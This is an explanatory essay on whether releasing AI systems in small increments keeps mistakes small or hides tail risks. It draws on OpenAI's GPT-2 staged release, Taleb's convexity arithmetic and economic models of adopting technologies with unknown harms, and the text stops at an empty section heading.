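# Does releasing AI in small increments keep mistakes small or hide tail risks?

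## What releasing AI in increments means and why it is disputed

Incremental release means putting an AI system into use in steps, with a chance to stop between steps. A developer might offer a weaker version before a stronger one, or let a few thousand people use a system before everyone can, and find and fix faults before the next step. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its form of this practice iterative deployment and treats it as a safety method.

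Supporters of releasing AI in increments say that no laboratory can anticipate everything people will do with a new system. Since mistakes will happen anyway, they argue, it is better for them to happen early, while the systems are weak and mistakes are easier to correct. Critics reply that minor failures are poor evidence about the risk of a severe one. A fault that appears once in many millions of uses, or only after years, can go unnoticed through every stage of release while more and more people come to depend on the same few systems.

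### The ways a release can be gradual

The most familiar way to release AI in increments is to raise a system's ability a little at a time. OpenAI measures ability against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could do severe harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Releasing such a model is a large step in ability, no matter how few people receive it.

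A developer can also give more people access to a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) starts with research in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), then moves to internal deployment (use within the company) and finally to external release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several levels of outside access: people may be able to use a model only through one app, send it requests from their own software, adjust it to their needs, or download it. The choice of early users affects which problems each stage can reveal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly because auditors may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings.

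An AI system can be given more authority without becoming more capable or reaching more users. For example, the same model in the same office can draft a payment for a clerk to approve or make the payment itself. Having a person review and approve each action before the system carries it out is usually called keeping a "human in the loop." In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects competition to remove that person as soon as they stop contributing anything. If he is right, some of the largest increments may come from customers changing a setting, with no release for anyone to review.

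The length of each step also matters, because a stage that ends before a harm has had time to develop does not test for that harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time frame and said that serious research on social effects needs anywhere from several weeks to years. Outsiders also learn little from a pause if the developer does not share what it learned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company made "many changes" during weeks of talks with US officials before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models, but did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

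A step can be small in one of these respects and very large in another. In August 2025 OpenAI published two "open-weight" models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, meaning that anyone could download their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The release was a modest step in ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI had retrained it as an attacker might. On most of the biological tests, one or more existing open models already came close to the retrained version. But OpenAI gave up control of the released models entirely. According to the model card, once the weights are out, the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

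Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues explain that determined people can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and that the developer cannot make users install a fix. A developer that keeps the weights private can at least attempt a rollback, withdrawing the faulty version and restoring the earlier one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says only that such developers can "in theory" restrict or block access. Private weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

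For these reasons there is no single correct way to stage a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that different levels of risk may call for gradual release, gated access or hosting. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to already know roughly how risky the system is, which staging is partly meant to establish.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first tried the method on GPT-2, a language model, meaning a program that learns to predict the next word in a text and can therefore write text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) that it would withhold this version and release a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive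 posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In a May update, the company named the method "staged release". The purpose was to give people time to assess the models and to evaluate the effects of each stage before the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report, describes it as leaving room to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

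| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withholds the larger versions for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Rates the misuse risk above that of the small model and well below that of the largest; shares the two bigger versions with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Has spoken with more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
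| November | 1.5 billion | Reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The partners learned about how GPT-2 could be misused and how well its text could be detected. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cites research in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Detection software was between 90% and about 95% accurate at spotting machine-written text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that by November, researchers on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had seen no instances of it, and said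 it could not be aware of every threat.

Nine months of monitoring showed that some harms were possible but observed none. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because for most of that time the public had only the smaller models, and only partners and people who had built their own had the full version. The replications also meant that withholding the full model gained less time with each month.

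OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the largest GPT-2 model because its writing was only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to score the credibility of each model's writing out of ten. The 355-million model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million model, but 0.84 higher than the 355-million model, which the public had received in May. Comparing each release only with the one before it makes every step look minor. This probably did not matter with GPT-2. But Bengio and colleagues, writing about open-weight models in general, warn that increases in risk that each look acceptable can compound over successive releases into a substantial total.

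OpenAI also could not take back the models it had already released, because it had published them for download. At each stage it could only decline to release the next one. Mowshowitz defends the GPT-2 release as a way of testing for harm "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", but that is true only of the versions that OpenAI had not yet published.

People disagreed at the time about whether any of this was necessary. An open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, urged OpenAI to publish the full model. The magazine then ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which opposed publication because fake media had never been so easy to make. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had released its own model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

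### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

By 2023 OpenAI had turned the experiment into a general policy. Its essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that planning without real-world experience is very hard, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and that it is better to deploy less powerful versions and learn from them. It wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It also argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

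The main difficulty with this plan appears in the same essay. OpenAI thought an AGI might speed up its own development, and that major changes could then come surprisingly quickly even if the transition had begun slowly. That would leave little time to learn between steps. The company said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it did not say what evidence would show such a shift.

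Two years later OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* framed the argument around two views of progress. In the discontinuous view, AI goes from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones in a single jump. Developers can then learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. In the continuous view, which the company now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which view they held.

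Whether small increments keep mistakes small depends on how closely the next system resembles the last. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit that description. Mowshowitz counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible jumps that have already happened. He also thinks that ChatGPT's launch mattered mainly because it set off a rush of money and attention into AI, an effect that had little to do with whether AI progresses gradually or in jumps. If he is right, a developer could study its users' conversations closely and still miss the largest consequence of releasing the product.

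OpenAI's recent language is more guarded. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, which covers the company's April 2026 statement, describes iterative deployment as one part of a wider resilience effort. Altman acknowledged in the statement that OpenAI might sometimes have to solve safety problems with governments and other developers before going further.

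### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, worked on the GPT-2 release and co-signed the May 2019 update. He praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one. He also said that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive in a jump.

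The 2019 documents support him on the main point. In February, OpenAI justified the delay by citing spam, fake news and impersonation, all of them uses of the existing model, and its May definition of staged release could also serve as a definition of iterative deployment. OpenAI's version has some support too. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was generating them. In November the company completed the last stage partly to provide a test case, although others had already released larger models. The exercise was therefore partly a rehearsal, though one can rehearse for gradual change as well as sudden change.

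Brundage thought the history of GPT-2 mattered because of the lesson people would take from it. If the lesson is that the worriers were wrong, he argued, the next person with a worry will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts, and the company will otherwise keep shipping. In 2019, OpenAI had held back first and looked for evidence afterwards. Who carries the burden of proof matters most for the rare or slow harms in dispute, because there is little evidence of them when the decision is made. Clark has since moved some way in the other direction. In remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

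Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI has stopped at least once, scrapping a new model's release over safety concerns in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What each side has to show

The supporters' argument holds only if the failures that incremental release lets through are small, reversible, visible before the next step so that people can correct them in time, and separate, so that one fault does not affect every user at once. Where harm grows faster than the error that causes it (a concave exposure), many small errors do less total harm than one large one, but only while they stay separate.

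Critics can make their case without overturning all four. They need to show only that some failures are rare, delayed, shared between many users, or hard to undo, and that those failures are bad enough to outweigh everything learned from the small steps. That is still a real burden, because a conceivable failure may not be likely, and a slower or more secretive developer might not have avoided it. GPT-2 does not settle the matter for either side. Nobody found a failure that needed undoing, but if they had, it would have been too late to undo it.

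## The arithmetic of small and large errors

The case for releasing AI in small steps depends on how fast harm grows with the size of a mistake, and on how far the small mistakes stay separate. If doubling a mistake exactly doubled its harm, one large mistake would do as much harm as many small ones of the same total size, and a developer would gain nothing by dividing it.

### Convex and concave exposure

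The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, calls a position convex when a random event can help much more than it can hurt, and concave when the reverse is true. The terms describe the curve on a graph of outcomes, which bends upward for a convex position and downward for a concave one. On average, uncertainty benefits people in a convex position and harms people in a concave one. Air travel is concave because surprises cause delays and extra costs, not early arrivals. Taleb calls things that gain from disorder "antifragile" and things that suffer from it fragile.

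An earlier essay, *Antifragility* (Taleb, 2011), gives the example of a grandmother who spends two hours in a room at 70°F. She would be much worse off with one hour at 0°F and another at 140°F, even though the average temperature is the same, because her health is concave with respect to temperature.

The same response is convex when harm counts as positive and concave when it counts as negative, as Taleb and West (2022) point out in *Working With Convex Responses*. If errors of size 1, 2 and 3 do harm of 1, 4 and 9, a graph of the harm bends upward (convex), but a graph of the payoff (−1, −4, −9) bends downward (concave). It is simplest to apply the labels to the payoff, so that a concave exposure means harm that accelerates with the size of the error.

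The rule behind all of this is Jensen's inequality, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a convex function f and an uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E means the average. In words, the average of the results is at least as high as the result of the average. For a concave function the sign turns round. Taleb illustrates the rule with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the average of the six squared numbers is about 15.17. A developer who works out the harm from a typical error will therefore underestimate the average harm whenever harm accelerates.

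### The right to discard failures

Taleb uses convexity to explain why trial and error produces useful inventions. A cook adds a spice to hummus, keeps the change if it tastes better, and discards it otherwise. Suppose each trial is worth +1 or −1 with equal odds. A cook who had to keep every result would average 0. A cook who can discard failures gets +1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. Raising the stakes to +10 or −10 increases the second cook's average to 5 but leaves the first cook's at 0, so more variation helps only the cook who can discard failures.

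Frequent chances to discard are worth more than a single chance at the end. Taleb makes this point about financial options, saying that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than one five-year option. In the hummus example, five changes that the cook judges one at a time bring an average total of 2.5. If the cook has to accept or reject all five together, the average is only about 0.94, because good and bad changes cancel each other out. This is a strong argument for small releases, because a developer that ships five changes together may be unable to drop the bad ones without losing the good ones.

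Taleb argues that trial and error "cannot be unconditionally effective", because errors also crash planes and bring down buildings. It works only where the gains are large and the errors are small or harmless, a condition that enthusiasts for experimentation tend to leave out. In cooking, for example, an error may mean only throwing out a spoonful of hummus.

A developer who can undo nearly every failure may still lose on average. Suppose half of all trials succeed, each success brings a gain of 1, and the developer can undo 99 in 100 failures without loss. If the remaining failure is permanent and causes a loss of L, the average trial is worth 0.5 − 0.005L, which is negative once L exceeds 100. At L = 1,000, the developer loses an average of 4.5 per trial.

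Discarding a product may also only move the loss to someone else. If a developer withdraws a faulty system after its users have lost 1, the developer ends up with 0 and the users with −1. Counting everyone, the average trial is worth 0 again. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) describes the same imbalance among bank traders, who collect large bonuses when risky trades pay off but do not repay an equal amount when the trades fail. *What is fragile?*, by the economics blogger Arnold Kling, quotes a sensible rule from the writer Scott Alexander: reduce variation where catastrophes hit people who did not choose the risk, and increase it where people can pick the good results. AI products can fall under both halves of the rule. Someone choosing between two chatbots benefits from variety, but the victim of a fraud committed with one of them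 did not choose the risk.

### One large error or a hundred small ones

Suppose the harm an error does is the square of its size. One error of size 100 causes 10,000 units of harm, while a hundred separate errors of size 1 cause 100 units in total. More generally, dividing an error of size 100 into n equal and separate parts reduces the total harm to 10,000/n.

The assumption that harm grows with the square of the error is only a convenient choice, and the result depends on it. If harm were proportional to the error, the large error and the hundred small ones would each do 100 units of harm in total. Small steps could even be worse if harm levelled off, as Taleb and West note it does once something is totally broken. If no single error could do more than 50 units of harm, the large error would do 50 and the hundred small ones would still do 100.

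Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, argue that harm must accelerate for anything breakable that has survived for long. Write Π(z) for the payoff from a shock of size z, so that harm is negative. Their condition for n greater than 1 is

Π(nz) < nΠ(z),

which holds up to the point at which the thing breaks. A large stone hurts more than the same weight in pebbles. If harm were proportional, they reason, a person would die within hours from the combined effect of touching objects and walking around the living room. The earth has close to 8,000 tremors a day below magnitude 2, and they do no damage.

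The argument is convincing for coffee cups and people because small shocks have had plenty of time to destroy the ones they could. A new technology has no such history, so the argument doesn't show that harm from AI grows faster than the size of the error. Supporters of small steps have to show this for each kind of harm.

In some cases it is clear why one large error does more harm than several small ones. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorized positions and sold roughly $70 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows share prices, in three days. Taleb and colleagues explain that the sale itself pushed prices down, so the bank lost far more than it would have on ten sales of $7 billion spread over several weeks or months. Under the square rule, the ten sales would cost a tenth as much, but only if the market recovered between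 them, because ten sales on the same afternoon would amount to one large sale.

### Errors that strike together

When errors strike at the same time, the harm is the square of their total and not the total of their squares. Suppose that each of the 100 errors has a mean of zero, so that it is as likely to push in one direction as the other, and a variance of 1, so that its typical size is 1. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Squaring the total produces 100 squares, which average 1 each, and 9,900 products of two different errors, which average ρ each. The expected harm is therefore

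100 × (1 + 99ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Expected harm | Share of the harm from one error of size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 51% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 between the small errors almost doubles the harm they do. At 0.1, they do about eleven times as much harm as they would if they were uncorrelated, though still much less than the large error.

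Smaller steps reduce expected harm only down to a limit set by ρ, the correlation between failures. If a developer divides a total error of 100 into n parts that occur together, the expected harm is 10,000 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.1, ten steps bring it down to 1,900 and a hundred steps to 1,090, but no number of steps can bring it below 1,000. Halving ρ to 0.05 while keeping a hundred steps reduces it to 595. Past a certain point, a developer reduces harm more by making failures less alike than by making steps smaller. Giving one model to a million people in ten batches does little to make their failures less alike, since everyone ends up with the same faults, so the batches help only if someone finds those faults early.

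Assuming that errors average zero is also optimistic, because it lets them cancel out. If each error averages 1 in the harmful direction, the expected harm when they strike together is 10,100, even with no correlation. A shared bias can therefore do as much damage as a shared cause. But if the errors strike separately and people recover fully in between, correlation does not affect the expected harm.

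A modest average correlation can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the 100 errors are unrelated on nine occasions out of ten and identical on the tenth. The average correlation is 0.1 and the average harm is 1,090, as before, but the harm is about 100 on an ordinary occasion and 10,000 on the rare one. Anyone who studied only the ordinary occasions would find no correlation.

In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to his book *Antifragile*, Taleb writes that when he was a trader, a correlation of 0.8 over one long period could become −0.2 over another, and that correlations changed even more abruptly in times of stress. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, but the rates in normal conditions may not hold in a crisis.

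### Errors that build up unseen

In their argument about cups and tremors, Taleb and Douady assume that small shocks leave nothing behind, but some errors do. Suppose that each release adds a fault of size 1, that nobody notices, and that the faults do no harm until their total reaches 100. The developer then has 99 releases without an incident. At the hundredth, all the faults take effect together and do 10,000 units of harm, as much as a single error of size 100, so the developer has gained nothing by taking small steps.

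How quickly people find faults can matter as much as how small the releases are. Suppose each of 100 releases adds one fault, and clearing the accumulated faults takes work equal to the square of their number. Clearing them after every release takes 1 unit of work each time, or 100 in all. Clearing them every ten releases takes 100 units each time, or 1,000 in all. In general, clearing them every m releases takes 100 × m units in total, so doubling the interval doubles the work.

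Fixing only the visible problems can make matters worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile* compares this kind of policy to firefighters putting out every small forest fire, which lets fuel build up for one they cannot control. A developer that blocks each harmful answer after a complaint, but leaves the underlying fault in the model, runs a similar risk even as its incident record improves.

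### When increments help

The arithmetic makes two of the supporters' four conditions more exact. "Small" must mean that no single step can cause a very large loss, and "separate" must mean that failures neither happen at the same time nor accumulate. The other two conditions still require that people see each failure before the next step and can undo it.

A small change to a system can carry a large risk, so the limit on losses has to apply to the worst outcome of a step, not just its average. Suppose that each of 100 steps usually causes an error of 1 but has a 1% chance of causing an error of 100. If harm is the square of the error, the expected harm over all the steps is 99 from the ordinary errors plus 10,000 from the rare ones, slightly more than the 10,000 from a single error of 100.

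It is also hard to establish a limit by estimating that large losses are unlikely, because the rarer an event is, the more a small mistake in the estimate matters. The appendix to *Antifragile* gives the example of an event three standard deviations from the average in a normal distribution (the bell curve), which should happen about once in 740 observations. If the true standard deviation is 5% higher than the estimate, the event becomes 60% more likely, and if it is 5% lower, 40% less likely. A cap on how much money an AI system can spend therefore gives firmer protection than a calculation that it will probably not spend too much. Taleb and Douady accordingly count "trial and error with bounded error" as robust, along with a bet on which the gambler can lose only the stake.

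Averages are even less useful when one failure can end the whole series because, as Taleb and West write, "to do well one must first survive". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) distinguishes the odds along one path through time from the odds across many separate cases. If one developer in a hundred causes a disaster, the average across all of them may still look good. But a society that suffers an irreversible disaster on the tenth of a hundred steps never gets the benefits of the remaining ninety.

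Rollback can become harder as a release succeeds. Suppose that people's reliance on a system grows by 1 with each release, and that the harm of withdrawing it is the square of that reliance. The harm is then 1 after the first release, 100 after the tenth and 2,500 after the fiftieth. The developer may still be technically able to withdraw the system, but it has much more reason not to. This dependence can build up even if every release works perfectly.

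### A test for accelerating harm

Since so much depends on whether harm accelerates, it would help to have a way of checking. Taleb and Douady propose one that needs only three outcomes: the outcome at a chosen level x, and the outcomes a distance Δ below and above it. In the form that Taleb and colleagues give, the test calculates

H = [f(x − Δ) + f(x + Δ)]/2 − f(x),

where f is the payoff. If H is clearly negative, things get worse faster on the bad side than they improve on the good side, and the exposure is concave. If H is near zero, harm is roughly proportional over that range. In the worked example, errors of 90 and 110 cost 8,100 and 12,100, an average of 10,100. An error of 100 costs 10,000, so H is −100.

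Taleb and Douady apply the test to an invented government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The average is 312.5 billion, so H is −112.5 billion. The government forecasts average unemployment correctly but underestimates the average deficit by more than a third.

The test can rank risks differently from an ordinary stress test, which estimates losses in one bad scenario. Taleb and colleagues tried it on 12 large US banks, using a simulated period of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. One bank's capital ratio, a measure of its cushion against losses, fell by about 15 percentage points. This was the second-largest loss, but the bank ranked only eighth or tenth for fragility, depending on the version of the test. Another bank lost less than 3 points and ranked ninth for losses but fourth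 for fragility, because its position worsened quickly when the scenario became slightly more severe. These results come from simulations, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it predicts which banks fail.

The test cannot detect a threshold more than Δ away from x. Suppose an error of size x does x units of harm up to 65, and 10,000 units above that. At x = 50 with Δ = 10, the harms on either side are 40 and 60. Their average is 50, the same as the harm at x, so the test detects no danger. With Δ = 20, the harms are 30 and 10,000, and their average of 5,015 reveals the danger. Taleb and Douady recommend widening the range for this reason, but Taleb and colleagues concede that there is "no obvious procedure" for deciding when to stop.

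The test also cannot reveal a risk that the model leaves out, as Taleb and Douady acknowledge. Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. For one of the 12 banks, separate tests of credit growth, credit losses and income gave values of H that added up to about −2.9 percentage points. When Taleb and colleagues worsened and improved all three together, H was −12.3, more than four times as large.

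AI developers face a more basic difficulty because they can observe the current release and the previous one, but the outcome at x + Δ depends on a release they have not made yet. They can simulate that outcome, as Taleb and colleagues did for the banks, or compare three past releases, which shows only whether harm has accelerated so far. In response to worries about imperfect models, Taleb and Douady argue that even a faulty ruler can show whether a child is growing. This is true as long as the ruler is wrong in the same way each time. If the next model can do something that no earlier model could, a simulation based on the earlier models may be wrong in a new way.

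### Criticisms of Taleb's framework

In *Creative Resilience*, a review of Taleb's *Antifragile* for *Nature*, Michael Shermer (2012) warned of hindsight and confirmation bias. Taleb had argued that size makes companies and animals fragile, citing failed mergers and extinct mammoths. Shermer pointed out that Apple and Google were flourishing and that many large mammals were doing well. He also complained that the book did not fully explain how to make a system antifragile.

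Taleb answered in a letter to *Nature*, *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, that the concept does not rest on historical examples. He wrote that measuring an item's fragility does not require its history or statistics, only an assessment of whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit". He is right about the definition, but whether a particular system accelerates toward harm is a question of fact that we cannot settle with mathematics. Shermer's warning applies to anyone who declares a whole technology convex or concave from a few convenient cases.

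Another criticism is that the right to discard is usually not free. The finance blog Falkenblog notes that financial options which gain from volatility have had poor average returns because buyers overpay, and argues that options in ordinary life are seldom free either. Astral Codex Ten similarly observes that Taleb's advice makes sense only if people systematically undervalue convexity. Taleb had already answered critics who compared his approach to buying lottery tickets. He replied that lotteries are artificial and have a known top prize, whereas research has no known upper limit and amounts to a "free option".

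That answer is more persuasive for a chemist testing dyes than for a company releasing AI, which has to pay for testing, monitoring and delay at every stage. If each step costs 100 to prepare and watch, and the earlier error of 100 is divided into separate parts, the total of harm and step costs is 10,100 for one step and 2,000 for ten. For a hundred steps it is 10,100 again, because the extra steps cost as much as they save in harm. The best number lies in between and depends on what each step costs and how much people learn from it, which economists have tried to model.

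## Models of how fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

Economists have built several models of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and their conclusions conflict. In some models it is best to go slowly until the danger is clearer, while in others it is best to go quickly because using the technology reveals the danger. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether people can reverse adoption, and whether they discover harm by waiting or only by using the technology.

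### When waiting is enough to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the sectors that can go back to the old technology do so at once, but others are stuck with the new one and the damage it does. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

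Every year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. If μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, the probability falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the worked example, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

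In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch to a new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected damage from being unable to switch back. The sectors with the least potential damage go first, and adoption speeds up later. They assume that an adopting sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back, and that damage would be between one and five times its output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the better technology should spread faster.

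How long to delay adoption depends on the risk that a sector can't stop using the technology once it has switched. If that risk is zero, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that each sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better, because it can drop the technology the moment harm appears.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. If firms count only the square root of the damage to society, full adoption takes about 30 years instead of 40. They may also adopt uses in the wrong order, since a use that greatly harms the public can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous uses until the technology has a longer record.

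The model supports gradual adoption, but not OpenAI's argument that people learn about products by releasing them. In the model, people learn as time passes, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, and they acknowledge that people might also learn from early use. People also learn little about slow harms by waiting. If a harmful technology took 100 years on average to cause a disaster, 20 years without one would lower the probability that the technology is harmful only from 20% to 17%.

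### When only use reveals harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of society that has adopted the technology, ranging from zero if nobody has to certainty if everyone has.

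When people can reverse adoption, this favors adopting everywhere at once unless harm is fairly likely. Let p be the probability of harm and w the weight given to the second period. Full early adoption is then worth

b − pd + w(1 − p)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared. With b = 1, d = 4, w = 0.9 and a 30% chance of harm, society loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.63 in the second, so adoption is worthwhile. A society that learns from use should accept a risk of harm of up to about 39%, compared with 25% for one that could not learn.

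A partial release is never the best choice in this version of the model. Benefits, damage and information all grow in proportion to the number of users, so releasing to half of them halves both the expected loss and the chance of discovering any harm. So being able to undo a release is not enough to justify making it gradual.

Partial release makes sense in Gans's model when adoption is permanent, because wide early use then leaves more people stuck with the technology if it proves harmful. With the same numbers, the best level of adoption is 100% at a 10% risk of harm, about 69% at 20%, about 45% at 27%, and zero at 30%. At 27%, society expects to lose from early adoption itself but accepts the loss to learn whether the technology is harmful. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript rather than its printed solutions, which contain algebraic slips.

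Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it treats harm as something researchers could find without releasing the technology. He thinks this assumption works for drugs and physical products, but less well where people change their behavior in response to the technology. For example, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless until many people use it and it has broader effects.

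Gans's result depends on wide use revealing harm before society has to decide again. If the harm takes longer to appear, early adoption brings the damage without the warning, and the 30% gamble in that example is no longer worth taking. Gans also assumes that damage is proportional to adoption. If damage grows faster than adoption, adopting everywhere at once becomes more harmful.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning, since in its model both using the technology and waiting provide information. Use is risky because the technology is irreversible, and waiting is undesirable because people are impatient. Limiting use now preserves the option of stopping later. The paper recommends speed limits that adapt over time, and proves that they are robust to firms' preferences and how they learn. This robustness is useful because a regulator will rarely know whether Gans's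 model or Acemoglu and Lensman's applies.

### Testing on a few users first

A small trial is worth most when the first few users reveal most of what there is to know. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this into their model. If m people test a system, the chance of learning about its risks is

(m/κ)^α, with α below 1,

where κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning. With α = 0.5 and κ = 10,000, a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test on 2,500 people has a 50% chance. In Gans's model, 100 people out of 10,000 would give only a 1% chance.

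The best policy is then to release a system to everyone if its expected harm is low. Otherwise the developer should test it on a limited group, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. The three economists cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

They also ask why developers would not do this by themselves. One reason is that most of the harm falls on other people. Making developers pay for that harm would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks, but it fails when developers are more optimistic than the public. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 million from a product that could do $100 million of harm. If society puts the chance of that harm at 10%, it expects $10 million of harm. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $1 million, so it releases the product. The developer may also go bankrupt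 before paying the full amount.

A tax set in advance could stop that release. But for each developer to run a test of the right size, the tax would have to depend on the developer's private beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the test size directly, then approve or reject the product based on the results.

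Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles gave different advice in 2023. They found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, they still favor liability where developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risks.

There is no case for testing first if the release is irreversible, because the results come too late to use. The regulator then has to allow or forbid the product based on its expected harm alone. The model also assumes that harm during the test is a noisy but unbiased estimate of later harm. If harm builds up slowly, every test would understate it. The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is the one who misjudges the risk, the recommended policy enforces that mistake.

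### Many small experiments or a few large ones

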